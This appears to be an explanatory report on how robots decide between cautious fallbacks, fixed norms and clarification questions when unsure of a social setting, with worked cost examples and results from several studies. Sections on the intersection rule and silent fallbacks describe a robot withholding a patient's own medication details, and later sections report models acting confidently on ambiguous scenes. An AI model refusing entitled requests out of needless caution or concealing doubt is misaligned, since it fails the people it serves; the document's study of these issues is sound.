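Penalising variance, meaning how widely the possible results are spread, is another way to make a planner cautious. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares the two methods in a simulated environment. One uses the worst of 100 sampled reward functions, and the other subtracts 100 times the variance. A variance penalty can favour a predictable result over one that is better in every case. At the door where p is 0.15, patient-room behaviour (going in quietly) has an average loss of 1.7 and a variance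 of 0.51. With a penalty of ten times the variance, its total is 6.8. A pause with a loss of 5 in both rooms would have no variance and a total of 5, so the robot would pause, even though going in quietly has a loss of at most 2 in either room.

Planning around expected costs seems better in settings the robot knows, but worst-case planning makes more sense in settings it was never told about, such as a chapel, provided it can tell that the setting is new.

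### Letting people fix the setting in advance

The third design relies as little as possible on the robot recognising its social setting. A hospital might allow its robot only in certain corridors, a pharmacy and three nurses' stations, and write rules for each place. The robot then has to locate itself on a map, which is usually easier than identifying the social situation.

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, provide a formal way to write such rules. An *institution* in their sense is a social situation described in the abstract, with four parts:

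$$\mathcal{I} = \langle \text{Arts}, \text{Roles}, \text{Acts}, \text{Norms} \rangle$$

"Arts" is short for artifacts, the objects that matter in the situation. In a football institution, the ball and goals are artifacts, goalkeeper and referee are roles, defending and attacking are actions, and norms connect them. A *grounding* links these abstract parts to real ones. When children play in a meadow, two trees may count as goalposts and Tom as the goalkeeper.

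The norms can say that someone in a role must or must not do something, that one action comes before another, or that an action has to take place at a particular artifact. A hospital could use the last kind to tie behaviour to a place:

$$\text{at}\big((\text{courier}, \text{speak}, \text{nursesStation})\big)$$

Under Tomic and colleagues' definition, this norm holds if the courier is at a nurses' station whenever it is speaking. Someone has to ground "courier" to the robot and "nursesStation" to the right desks. To use the same norms on another ward, the hospital would change only which desks "nursesStation" refers to.

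Software can check a sequence of actions against the norms. In one example, a robot pays a seller called Sally in cash and receives a battery, which satisfies the rules of a trading institution. In another, Sally hands back the cash, which breaks the rules because cash doesn't count as the goods. Two robots also played a chasing game, one as runner and the other as catcher. A child then took over as runner, which required changing only the assignment of roles. These demonstrations show that the framework can run on real robots, but they don't measure how often it prevents bad behaviour.

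A rule about how many participants must fill each role can add a safeguard. The chasing game requires exactly one runner and one catcher, and a delivery institution could likewise require exactly one nurse. If nobody fills that role, the robot doesn't start the handover. It would still need a badge reader or something similar to confirm that the person in front of it is the nurse.

Tomic and colleagues concentrate on checking behaviour once the institution and its grounding are known. They treat recognising the institution, such as deciding whether two people with a ball are playing football, basketball or tennis, as a separate problem. This mostly helps a cautious fallback, because a person has identified the institution in advance, with a clear view and time to ask the staff.

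But people can specify a place's social setting in advance only if it doesn't change. The map will still show a room as an office when a doctor is using it to break bad news. Tomic and colleagues also acknowledge that several institutions can apply at once, as when children playing a game at school still have to obey the school's rules. They leave the relations between institutions to later work. A patient on a trolley in a corridor is one such case. A hospital that uses fixed settings would need a second layer of caution for such events, perhaps letting the robot do only what the rules for both a corridor and a patient's room allow.

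Keeping the robot out of other places also means it saves less work. If it delivers only to nurses' stations, a nurse has to carry each packet the rest of the way. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for medication, since the nurse would probably want to check the packet anyway, but the same restriction would rule out most of the job for a humanoid that is supposed to help at the bedside.

### When the strictest norm is a bad one

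Norms reflect what people expect, which may be unfair or out of date. This is a serious objection to all three designs, because they can treat following norms as the safe choice. A robot receptionist that asks every visitor to uncover their face follows a common workplace norm and insults a woman who wears a veil for religious reasons. People may also keep up a norm that most of them privately dislike because each believes the others support it, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. A survey of what staff expect would then give the robot a rule that most of them dislike.

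The objection is especially strong against the intersection rule, because a bad prohibition in just one plausible setting is enough to block an action. Suppose that on one ward, staff customarily discuss elderly patients' medication with their children and not with the patients. A robot that thinks it may be on that ward won't tell an elderly woman what is in her own medicine packet, even when she asks. It avoids breaking the local norm by treating her as if she couldn't manage her own affairs.

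In reply, a defender of cautious fallbacks can distinguish between obeying a norm and enforcing it. A robot that lowers its voice for ten seconds while it works out where it is restrains only itself, and does little harm even if the norm of silence turns out to be pointless. A robot whose fallback is limited to its own conduct would never ask a visitor to remove a veil. This answers the objection when the restraint is brief and doesn't burden anyone much.

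A robot that stays silent as a cautious fallback fails a patient who wants to know what medication she is taking, because she is entitled to that information. A better fallback would let people waive the norms that exist for their own protection. The patient could tell the robot to read the label aloud, and the ward's custom against doing so would no longer apply. A visitor who says the patient won't mind couldn't waive the custom for her, so the robot would have to know which of them was speaking.

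## The case for asking a human

A delivery robot looking through a hospital door detects a desk, a chair and a computer screen, and fails to infer that there is a patient behind the curtain. A nurse walking past would know, so the robot could ask. A *clarification question* is one that a robot asks a person before acting, to settle which setting or norm applies. The answer can tell the robot about something it can't see, whereas a robot that guesses or defaults to caution has only what it has already sensed.

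One answer can also spare the robot a lot of inference later. Hemachandra and Walter's *Information-Theoretic Dialog to Improve Spatial-Semantic Representations* describes a robotic wheelchair for a long-term care facility that learns its surroundings on a guided tour. If the guide says that the kitchen is "down the hallway" and several rooms fit, the wheelchair can wait until it is near one of them and ask, "Is the kitchen in front of me?" In one test, five questions raised its estimate of the probability that a particular room was the lounge from 14 to 99 per cent. The robot in *Active Exploration based on Information Gain by Particle Filter* (2022) drives to wherever an answer would teach it most and asks, "What kind of place is this?" A room's usual purpose rarely changes, so one answer can guide hundreds of deliveries. But a social situation, such as a doctor breaking bad news, may be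 over in half an hour, so the robot would have to ask each time.

### What an answer is worth

A question takes up somebody's time, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely to save more than that. Decision theorists call the expected saving the *value of information*. Let L(p) be the expected cost of the cheapest behaviour when the probability of a patient's room is p, and let p_y be that probability after the robot hears the answer y. The value of the question is then

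$$\text{VoI} = L(p) - \sum_y P(y)\,L(p_y)$$

and the robot should ask if this is greater than the cost of asking. An answer that wouldn't change the robot's behaviour saves nothing.

At the door where p is 0.15, the expected loss on the invented scale used earlier is 3.0 for office behaviour, 1.7 for patient-room behaviour and 1 for pausing, so the lowest, L(p), is 1. Suppose asking a question adds a loss of 0.5. If the person is always right, the robot can always pick the harmless behaviour, and its only loss is the 0.5 from asking.

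Suppose the person is right 90 per cent of the time in either kind of room, and the robot asks at 1,000 doors, 150 to patients' rooms and 850 to offices. The person says "patient's room" at 135 of the patients' rooms and, wrongly, at 85 of the offices. After that answer, the probability p that the room is a patient's is 135/220, or about 0.61. Patient-room behaviour then has the least expected harm, and it does 2 units of harm at each of the 85 offices, or 170 in total.

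The robot hears "office" at the other 780 doors, 15 of which lead to patients' rooms. After that answer, p is 0.02 and office behaviour has the lowest expected loss. It does 20 units of harm at each of the 15 patients' rooms, or 300 in total. Harm across all 1,000 doors comes to 470 units and the questions add another 500, for a total of 970, or 0.97 per door. Pausing at every door would total 1,000, so asking is only slightly better.

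| The person is right | p after "patient's room", and the cheapest behaviour | p after "office", and the cheapest behaviour | Expected cost, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1, patient-room behaviour | 0, office behaviour | 0.50 |
| 90% of the time | 0.61, patient-room behaviour | 0.02, office behaviour | 0.97 |
| 80% of the time | 0.41, pause | 0.04, office behaviour | 1.39 |

Asking someone who is right 80 per cent of the time is worse than pausing straight away. If this person says "patient's room", p rises only to 0.41 and the robot's best choice is still to pause, so it has interrupted someone without changing what it does. Asking breaks even with pausing when the person is right about 89 per cent of the time.

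Asking the same unreliable person can be worthwhile when the alternatives are worse. With the urgent antibiotic from the previous section, the penalty for pausing rises above 1, and the robot's best choice without asking is to go in quietly, with a penalty of 1.70. If it first asks the person, who is right 80 per cent of the time, the penalty falls to 1.44, as long as the exchange takes only a few seconds. Asking is also more useful when the robot can reuse the answer. On routine deliveries, this person's answer reduces the penalty by only 0.11 per visit, but if it concerns the permanent use of the room, the total reduction makes up for the penalty of asking by the fifth visit.

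Being less sure doesn't always make a question more valuable. At a door where p is 0.45, the robot is more uncertain than at 0.15, yet asking someone who is right 90 per cent of the time leads to a total loss of 1.15, compared with 1 for pausing without asking. Even if the person says "office", there is still an 8 per cent chance of a patient, which is too high for office behaviour, so the robot has to pause anyway.

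Many systems decide whether to ask a human by measuring their uncertainty, often with entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. An entropy rule would favour asking at a probability of 0.45 over asking at 0.15, and it would treat doubt about a drug's name the same as doubt about which side of a corridor to use.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using simulated users. The paper's own method, REVOIR, estimates the value of information. On ambiguous factual questions, methods based on uncertainty gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's unstated preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked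 about five times as many questions. REVOIR also asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards, which supports the earlier argument for acting first when a mistake is easy to repair.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a similar rule in guessing games where identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With the same penalty per question, their system kept asking until it was much more certain of the disease than of the animal. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, in one series of tests it fell behind when the penalty was high, and at the highest penalty the best policy was to ask nothing. The rule depends on probabilities supplied by the language model, and such models often misjudge when they need to ask.

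### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to decide whether to ask a question in a broadly similar way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) explain these choices by *expected regret*, the average amount someone stands to lose by taking the best available action now instead of acting with full information. This equals the value of a perfect answer, so for the robot at p = 0.15 it is 1.

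In their first experiment, 125 people read scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could reply by listing everything, listing only the soft drinks, listing only the cocktails, or asking what the customer wanted. These replies resemble the robot's options. Listing one type of drink means guessing what the customer wants, while listing everything is a cautious fallback that suits any customer but takes longer. The researchers varied how predictable the customer's taste was and whether there were two or four drinks of each type.

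Being unsure of the customer's taste led people to ask more often mainly when the list was long, which made listing everything laborious. When the list was short, being unsure made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they were more likely to list everything instead.

The model reproduces this with a short calculation. Let a correct short answer be worth 1, let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely type, and let δ be the cost of reciting the whole list. Guessing has an expected regret of ε and reciting has one of δ, so the best action has an expected regret R equal to the smaller of the two. The probability of asking is

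$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(R-c)}}$$

where c is the regret at which asking becomes an even bet and τ sets how sharply the probability rises around it. With the average fitted values (τ = 3.60, c = 0.18), R is 0.32 when the list is long and the taste unpredictable, and the formula gives a 62 per cent chance of asking. In the other three conditions R is between 0.11 and 0.17, and the chance is between 44 and 49 per cent. More uncertainty can't raise R above the cost of the fallback. The model matched how often people asked, but it missed their tendency to pick whichever type of drink the story mentioned last.

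In the second experiment, 120 participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take various actions after an instruction, such as to fetch a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. The researchers excluded two participants for failing attention checks. Mistakes could be trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

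Going from no doubt to some doubt raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but further doubt did not raise it more. Ratings for acting without asking fell by about 26 points with some doubt and by another 8 with more. Some of that fall may come from the format, because people rated each cabinet separately and may have divided their answer among them. Tsvilodub and colleagues infer that people first use a rough threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare the actions.

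Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only about 4.5 points. A robot that uses a table of how bad each mistake is would respond much more strongly, since making every mistake ten times as bad makes an answer ten times as valuable. People may be more careful with a real sledgehammer than their ratings of imagined scenes suggest, but a robot designed to copy human habits might give too little weight to the stakes. The experiments also didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask.

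### What an interruption costs

The figure of 0.5 for a question can't be right at every moment, because a second question a minute after the first is more annoying. Hemachandra and Walter already counted the time since the last question in the wheelchair's costs. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a cost that is highest just after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum:

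$$C(\Delta t) = \begin{cases} C_{\max} - (C_{\max}-C_{\min})\,\dfrac{\Delta t}{T}, & \Delta t < T\\[4pt] C_{\min}, & \Delta t \ge T \end{cases}$$

Here Δt is the time since the last question, and T is how long the cost of asking takes to reach its minimum. Suppose the delivery robot's cost falls from 2 to 0.5 over ten minutes. At p = 0.15, a perfect answer saves 1 on a routine delivery, so the robot may ask again after just under seven minutes. With the urgent antibiotic, a perfect answer saves 1.7, so the robot may ask again after two minutes.

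Ghose and colleagues tested their interruption cost in collaborative cooking, where the robot must work out which dish the person is making. The robot asks a question when the entropy of its guesses exceeds the interruption cost, scaled for the number of possible dishes. In 967 simulated sessions, it asked an average of 1.94 questions per session. The questions raised the share of steps at which its top guess was correct from 57.5 per cent to between 75 and 79 per cent, depending on the language model. They also cut unnecessary steps per session from 4.9 to between 3.1 and 4.1.

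Two questions per meal seems a small burden for that benefit. But a simulated cook doesn't get annoyed, and the only trials with people were three sessions with members of the research group. The assumption that annoyance rises in a straight line with the number of questions is plausible, but nobody has yet checked it against people's actual irritation.

Some evidence suggests that a robot should space out its requests more when people are busy. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had 140 people play an IT administrator in a virtual office, where a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. When they had free time, how often the robot had asked before did not significantly affect their willingness to help. The busier they were, the more a history of frequent requests put them off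 helping.

People also varied a great deal in how willing they were to help. A robot that learned each person's willingness, and accounted for how busy they were and how often it had asked them, made fewer requests than robots with simpler models and still got more help on average. In a hospital, robots would also have to track the requests each nurse gets from all of them, because a robot that hasn't asked anything all morning may be the fourth one to stop the same nurse.

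### Asking often enough to meet a target

A designer who can't put a number on how bad each outcome would be can choose a success rate instead. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which makes a robot ask often enough to reach that rate. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", a language model proposes four possible next steps. The software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

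These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the researchers correct for them with *conformal prediction*, a technique that sets a threshold from past cases. They collect, for instance, 400 example situations in which they know the right step, and look up the probability that the model gave to it each time. For a success rate of 85 per cent, they set the threshold so that the right step reaches it in slightly more than 85 per cent of the examples. In a new situation x, the robot keeps the options

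$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{\,y : f(x)_y \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

where f(x)_y is the model's probability for option y and 1 − q̂ is the threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

If new situations come from the same mix as the examples, the remaining options will include the right one at the chosen rate, even when the model's probabilities are poor. A worse model only makes the robot ask more often. In an office kitchen, a wheeled robot with an arm chose the right plan in 87 per cent of tasks with KnowNo, compared with 62 per cent when it never asked. With KnowNo, it asked for help in 67 per cent of tasks, while a simpler method had to ask in 81 per cent to do as well. In a test using the older GPT-3.5 model and no physical robot, KnowNo asked for help in 86 per cent of tasks. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose,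 so a robot doing ordinary work might ask much less.

The guarantee's main weakness in social settings is that it counts every failure equally. If 85 per cent of doors lead to offices, a robot could meet an 85 per cent target by being right at every office and wrong at every patient's room. KnowNo's threshold can also rule out an unlikely setting where a mistake would be harmful, as the cautious fallback's threshold could. The hospital could require a higher success rate, but the robot would then ask more questions everywhere, including where a mistake would be harmless.

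Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly and that people answer faithfully. A curtain that hides the bed undermines the first assumption, unless the examples include similar curtains.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions or account for risk. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options remain and the robot needs less help. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks for testing such methods, mentions a version of KnowNo that accounts for the risk of the uncertain action, which matters most at the hospital door. KnowNo itself remains a standard example, and *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) uses it to show how a system can limit the risk of failure when it cannot verify each action.

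### What a question gives away

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question can have no information value and still be polite, signal a commitment or affect a relationship. Some of these effects are harmful.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students. If the robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob, it implies that it is willing to punch one of them. Refusing to punch Alice afterwards doesn't correct this impression, because the robot may still seem willing to punch Bob. The paper draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people expect a cooperative speaker to say only what is relevant, and the robot's question is relevant only if the robot might obey.

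Robots made this mistake because their software resolved ambiguity before checking whether the action was permissible. Jackson and Williams reverse the order. For each possible meaning of the instruction, the robot makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates carrying it out there. It records whether it can do so without a forbidden action or result and, if not, why not. Its reply depends on how many meanings pass this test.

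| Instruction | Meanings that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook (there are two) | Both | Asks which one the person wants |
| Get the vase (one is plastic, and the robot must not move the fragile one) | One | Says that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it can't get the other, and fetches it |
| Destroy the notebook | None | Explains why it can't destroy either |

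When several meanings of an instruction are permissible, the robot mentions only those, so it never offers a forbidden act as an option. The method becomes impractical for an instruction like "Take the thing to the place", which could have hundreds of meanings. Jackson and Williams suggest that in such cases the robot could name the words it didn't understand.

In a test of the method, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, someone alone in an office tells a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether the person means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

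People who saw Pepper ask were more likely to think it considered the theft permissible, and they also judged the theft more permissible themselves. The evidence for the first effect is far stronger, with a Bayes factor of about 12,900 compared with 19 for the second. The Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit a difference in the predicted direction than no difference. People also rated the Pepper that refused as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

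The experiment had no video with a neutral reply, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it. Jackson and Williams acknowledge both possibilities, but they cite earlier studies of their own in which people became more permissive after hearing such questions. Either way, a robot that asks which cash box to steal gives a worse impression than one that refuses.

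### Questions about the setting

Jackson and Williams studied ambiguous instructions, so applying their results to doubts about the setting is an inference. A robot that asks a visitor, "May I read this prescription aloud here?" will probably give the impression that it reads out prescriptions to strangers elsewhere. Asking "Is there a patient in this room?" would get the information it needs without suggesting that. A robot should therefore probably ask about the setting without mentioning the action it is unsure about.

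Before asking a human, the robot can test its plan against the norms of every plausible setting. If the plan is acceptable in all of them, the robot doesn't need to ask, and if it is forbidden in all of them, the robot should drop it without asking.

A robot can't identify its setting by ruling out those where an action would be forbidden, as it can with the possible meanings of a request. Someone who says "get the vase" has a particular vase in mind, and it is reasonable to assume they mean one the robot is allowed to move. But whether a room is an office doesn't depend on what anyone intends. If the robot may read a label aloud in an office but not in a patient's room, it can't conclude from this that it is in an office.

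Asking a question can also break a norm. Speaking at normal volume in a patient's room had a cost of 5 in the earlier table. If the robot asks its question aloud from the doorway at p = 0.15, the expected cost of asking rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.25. This is higher than the cost of pausing, so even a perfect answer would not justify asking. In the office where a doctor is breaking bad news, asking whether the conversation is private would interrupt it. The robot would do better to ask someone in the corridor or send a message to the nurses' station.

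### Whom to ask

The person most willing to answer may not be the right one to ask. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) proposes that a robot in trouble should ask whoever gave it its last command or, failing that, whoever is closest, because these people are more willing to help. But at the door of a patient's room, the closest person may be a visitor.

The table gives hypothetical examples of how a patient, a visitor and a nurse might differ. Hospitals have their own rules on consent.

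| What the robot wants to know | Patient | Visitor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a patient in this room? | Knows, but may be asleep | Usually knows | Knows |
| Is this a bad time to come in? | Knows how they feel | May not know about treatment in progress | Usually knows best |
| May I say the name of the drug aloud? | Can agree | Can't agree for the patient | Knows the rules, but not always the patient's wishes |

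The first two rows are about facts, so the robot can weigh the answers by how reliable each person is, as in the worked example. For permission, however, *Proactive Service Agents* separates a system's beliefs from its authorization, and only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change the authorization. If a visitor says "she won't mind," the robot can update its beliefs, but its authorization stays the same.

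The wording of a question also affects who can answer it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) argues that a robot should consider a person's ability to answer as well as how much it would learn from the answer. Anyone who can see past the curtain can say whether there is a patient in the room, but few people could list the norms that apply there. According to *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024), asking about the specific difficulty also works better than asking someone to rephrase an instruction.

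The person who loads the packet may be the best one to ask about facts that don't change. A nurse or pharmacist probably knows what kind of room the packet is going to, is already dealing with the robot, and can answer where no visitor will overhear. They also gave the robot its last command, so they should be fairly willing to help. But they can't know who will be in the room when the robot gets there.

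Bystanders may not answer. In the virtual office, people led the robot to the right room after only 29.3 per cent of its 1,260 requests and ignored 45.3 per cent of them. One participant thought the robot should ask only the employees responsible for it. At that rate, a perfect answer worth 1 would save only 0.29 per request on average, less than the 0.5 penalty for asking. Telling a robot what a room is takes much less effort than walking it there, so people may well respond more often, but asking would be worthwhile only if they answered more than 50 per cent of requests.

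## Whether robots can tell when they have misread a setting

If a robot confidently labels a patient's room as an office, it has no reason to pause, lower its voice or ask anyone. Cautious fallbacks and clarification questions therefore help only if the robot is unsure about the settings it is likely to misread. A robot that acts on its best guess also needs some sign of trouble before it can repair a mistake.

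*Calibration* is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a robot is 90 per cent confident in its label at each of 200 doors, it is well calibrated when about 180 of those labels are correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\big|$$

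Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, N is the total, acc_m is the share of the group that is correct, and conf_m is the group's average confidence. If only 160 of the 200 labels are correct, the gap for that group is 0.1. A perfectly calibrated system scores 0.

A robot can score 0 and still be unable to tell which of its readings are wrong. Suppose it labels 1,000 rooms "office" with 94 per cent confidence each time, and 940 of them are offices. Its calibration is perfect, but it is just as confident about the other 60, which are patients' rooms with the bed behind a curtain. With the invented costs used earlier and people who always answer correctly, its best policy is to ask at all 1,000 doors, at a cost of 500. If its confidence fell at the 60 curtained rooms and rose to certainty elsewhere, it could ask only at those 60, at a cost of 30. The robot therefore needs to be less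 confident when it is wrong, as well as right about its average accuracy. An accuracy figure, such as the 94 per cent for Banisetty and colleagues' image classifier, does not show whether a robot meets either requirement.

### Cues in plain view

A robot can't use a cue to detect that it has misread a setting if it ignores the cue. Zhao and colleagues tested planners on 550 simulated scenarios covering eleven everyday tasks, such as crossing a road or joining a queue. In each scenario, the planner could reach its goal with or without breaking a social norm. The instruction never mentioned the norm, but the image showed what made it relevant. Across all trials with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 per cent and followed the norm in 24.7 per cent. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

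The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help with the same scenarios:

| Help given, besides the image and the goal | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad type of norm, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
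| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description contained no rule, only information already visible in the image, yet it worked almost as well as stating the rule. Gemini must therefore have already encoded most of the norms, but failed to link something in the image to a norm it could have applied. General norms from the database hardly helped, because the planner still had to identify which of them were relevant to this scene.

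A planner that missed a cue may have failed to see it, or may have seen it and not treated it as important. A person wrote each description and chose which facts to include, so the inclusion of a fact is a strong hint that it matters. Giving Gemini the broad type of norm doubled compliance without describing the scene, so in many cases Gemini could find the cue once it was prompted to look. A designer could easily try this by prompting the robot to check for signs of privacy, illness or a conversation in progress before it plans.

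Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to write such a hint from the image. It identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of scenarios, and its hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2 per cent. A robot could use a separate model like this to check its reading of the setting, although the model would still be wrong about a third of the time.

The comparison used only Gemini, and nobody checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so better retrieval might have helped more. The scenes were synthetic and the tasks short, without the noise of real sensors, and the researchers don't regard their norms as universal. They measured how often planners overlooked a norm but not how confident the planners were, so the results don't show whether planners were less confident when they overlooked one.

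Two other studies support the idea that models handle norms better in text than in pictures. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about norms such as knocking before entering, first as text and then as four-panel comic strips. The models answered 95.33 per cent of questions correctly from the text and 83.58 per cent from the comics. Some of the gap could come from comics that left out part of the story. But two outside evaluators, who each checked one of the five norms, agreed with the researchers' answers on 95.83 per cent of questions about the comics, so at least those comics were clear enough for people. The models are now old, and a comic strip is in one respect easier to read than a robot's camera feed, because an artist has already chosen what to show.

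*RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 models on whether a robot's proposed action would be appropriate, using more than 2,000 short videos, mostly filmed or generated from a robot's point of view. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 79.5 on a combined scale, compared with 86.9 for the average person. Adding a written description of fine visual details improved one open model's score. The researchers dropped every action on which their annotators disagreed too much, which makes the scoring fairer but removes many of the cases in which a robot should be unsure.

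### Newer models that are told where they are

More recent models do much better when someone else supplies the setting. Kim and colleagues scored models on 750 episodes in the LUDIUS household simulation. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5 per cent of them, while the much older GPT-4o passed 24.3 per cent. Grok 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with 87 per cent, on a group of episodes that tests the norms of a specific household, a family celebrating the Korean Lunar New Year.

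Kim and colleagues tested seven models on 11 episodes with the rules reversed, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Models that passed an episode under the original rule also passed it under the reversed rule in 56 of 57 cases, so they weren't just repeating familiar customs. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to write its own rules for each ward.

However, the simulation supplied the room, the house rules and each speaker's identity, so the scores measure how well models follow norms more than how well they recognise settings. A robot that follows supplied rules this faithfully could even be more dangerous after a misreading, because if its map wrongly lists a patient's room as an office, it may follow the office rules there just as reliably. A direct test would be to give the model a false room name and check whether it uses the camera view to flag the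 error.

In the episodes, models were good at deciding whether to act, wait or ask when an instruction was ambiguous. Averaged over each developer's best model, the top three of 15 skills had pass rates of about 88 per cent, and this was one of them. Models were worse at judging their own limits. The most common failure in the safety episodes was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult. The wording of an ambiguous instruction gives a model a reason to ask, but a model that has misread the room may have none.

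### Missing evidence

The curtain in the patient's room hides the bed but is itself visible, so a careful observer would conclude that part of the room is out of sight and that the label might be wrong. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this kind of caution with 1,404 pairs of physics videos. The viewer can work out what will happen in one video of each pair, but a single change in the other, such as hiding part of the scene, makes the outcome impossible to determine.

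A model scored well only if it answered when it could and abstained otherwise. The best of 16 models scored 0.292 out of 1. Yet the models' internal activity seemed to contain information about whether a video was answerable. A simple classifier trained on that activity could tell the difference with a score of up to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers could also make a model abstain or stop abstaining by altering the activity in a single layer. The models detected an impossibility described in text about four times as readily as missing visual evidence.

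A hospital's engineers could in principle read this internal signal directly from an open model and treat it as a warning. Nobody has shown that this works for social settings, and predicting whether a ball will land in a cup is very different from judging whether there is a patient behind a curtain.

Tests closer to robots' actual tasks also find that models often fail to abstain. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists eight reasons why a robot should not simply carry out an instruction, including false premises and missing objects, and finds that models often act anyway. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) reports that models answering questions about their surroundings did better when the absence of something was an obvious clue. Uncertain agents also either stopped searching too early or kept searching needlessly, so a robot that detects its own uncertainty may still respond badly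 to it.

Training may be part of the cause. If a developer rewards a model only for the right final answer, a confident guess usually scores higher than an admission of doubt. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) instead gives separate rewards for first describing the image and then judging whether that description justifies a conclusion. In the paper's example, a model correctly notes that some capsules have no label but treats them as vitamins anyway. A single reward for the final answer can't distinguish this overconfidence from misreading the image.

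This training considerably increased how often a small model declined to answer because an image was ambiguous, and barely changed its accuracy on clear images. The researchers counted a confident refusal as wrong, so the model couldn't succeed just by refusing more. They also tested it on images that three leading models had all judged ambiguous. The same method might teach a robot to say "I can see a desk and a drawn curtain, so this could be a patient's room", but only if the designer has enough examples of similarly ambiguous rooms.

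### Confidence that says nothing

The most detailed evidence on whether robots can judge their own diagnoses comes from object-handling tasks, so it applies to social settings only by analogy. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that failed to lift or find something. They created each failure, for instance by weakening the grip or hiding the target, so they knew its cause. They gave six open vision-language models images of the attempt, and each model chose a cause or "cannot be determined" and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

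The models' stated confidence didn't indicate whether their answers were right. On failed grasps, Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 every time, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when it answered that the cause couldn't be determined. When the researchers removed that option, the numbers varied a little but still didn't track correctness. Two other measures, the probability the model assigned to its answer and how often it repeated the answer over five runs, were mostly no better. The exception was Pixtral, which also received the arm's force readings as text. It assigned higher probabilities to its answers when it was right (a correlation of 0.50), but its stated confidence was higher when it was wrong (−0.44).

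Some models at first looked cautious because they nearly always answered "cannot be determined". The researchers then moved that option from the bottom of the list to the top. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they tested this way, refusals fell from 78–100 per cent to 0–6 per cent. With the refusal option at the top, Qwen chose whatever came second in 33 of 35 failed grasps. A hospital that tried only one version of the prompt could have mistaken the refusals for good judgement. Two models kept refusing to diagnose failed grasps in every version, but one of them also refused to diagnose most failures whose cause was visible.

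Perception was again the weak point. Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano correctly identified the cause of a failed search from images about 40 per cent of the time when they could not refuse. When they were given the key fact in one sentence, Pixtral was right 90 per cent of the time and Cosmos3-Nano 100 per cent.

Pathak and Krishna also calculated when a robot should ask for help. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 because the robot has to undo it and start again, and a question costs 3. The person names the right cause 80 per cent of the time, gives no useful answer 15 per cent of the time, and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

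$$\text{act: } p + 11(1-p) = 11 - 10p$$

$$\text{ask: } 3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11-10p) + 0.05 \times 11 = 6 - 1.5p$$

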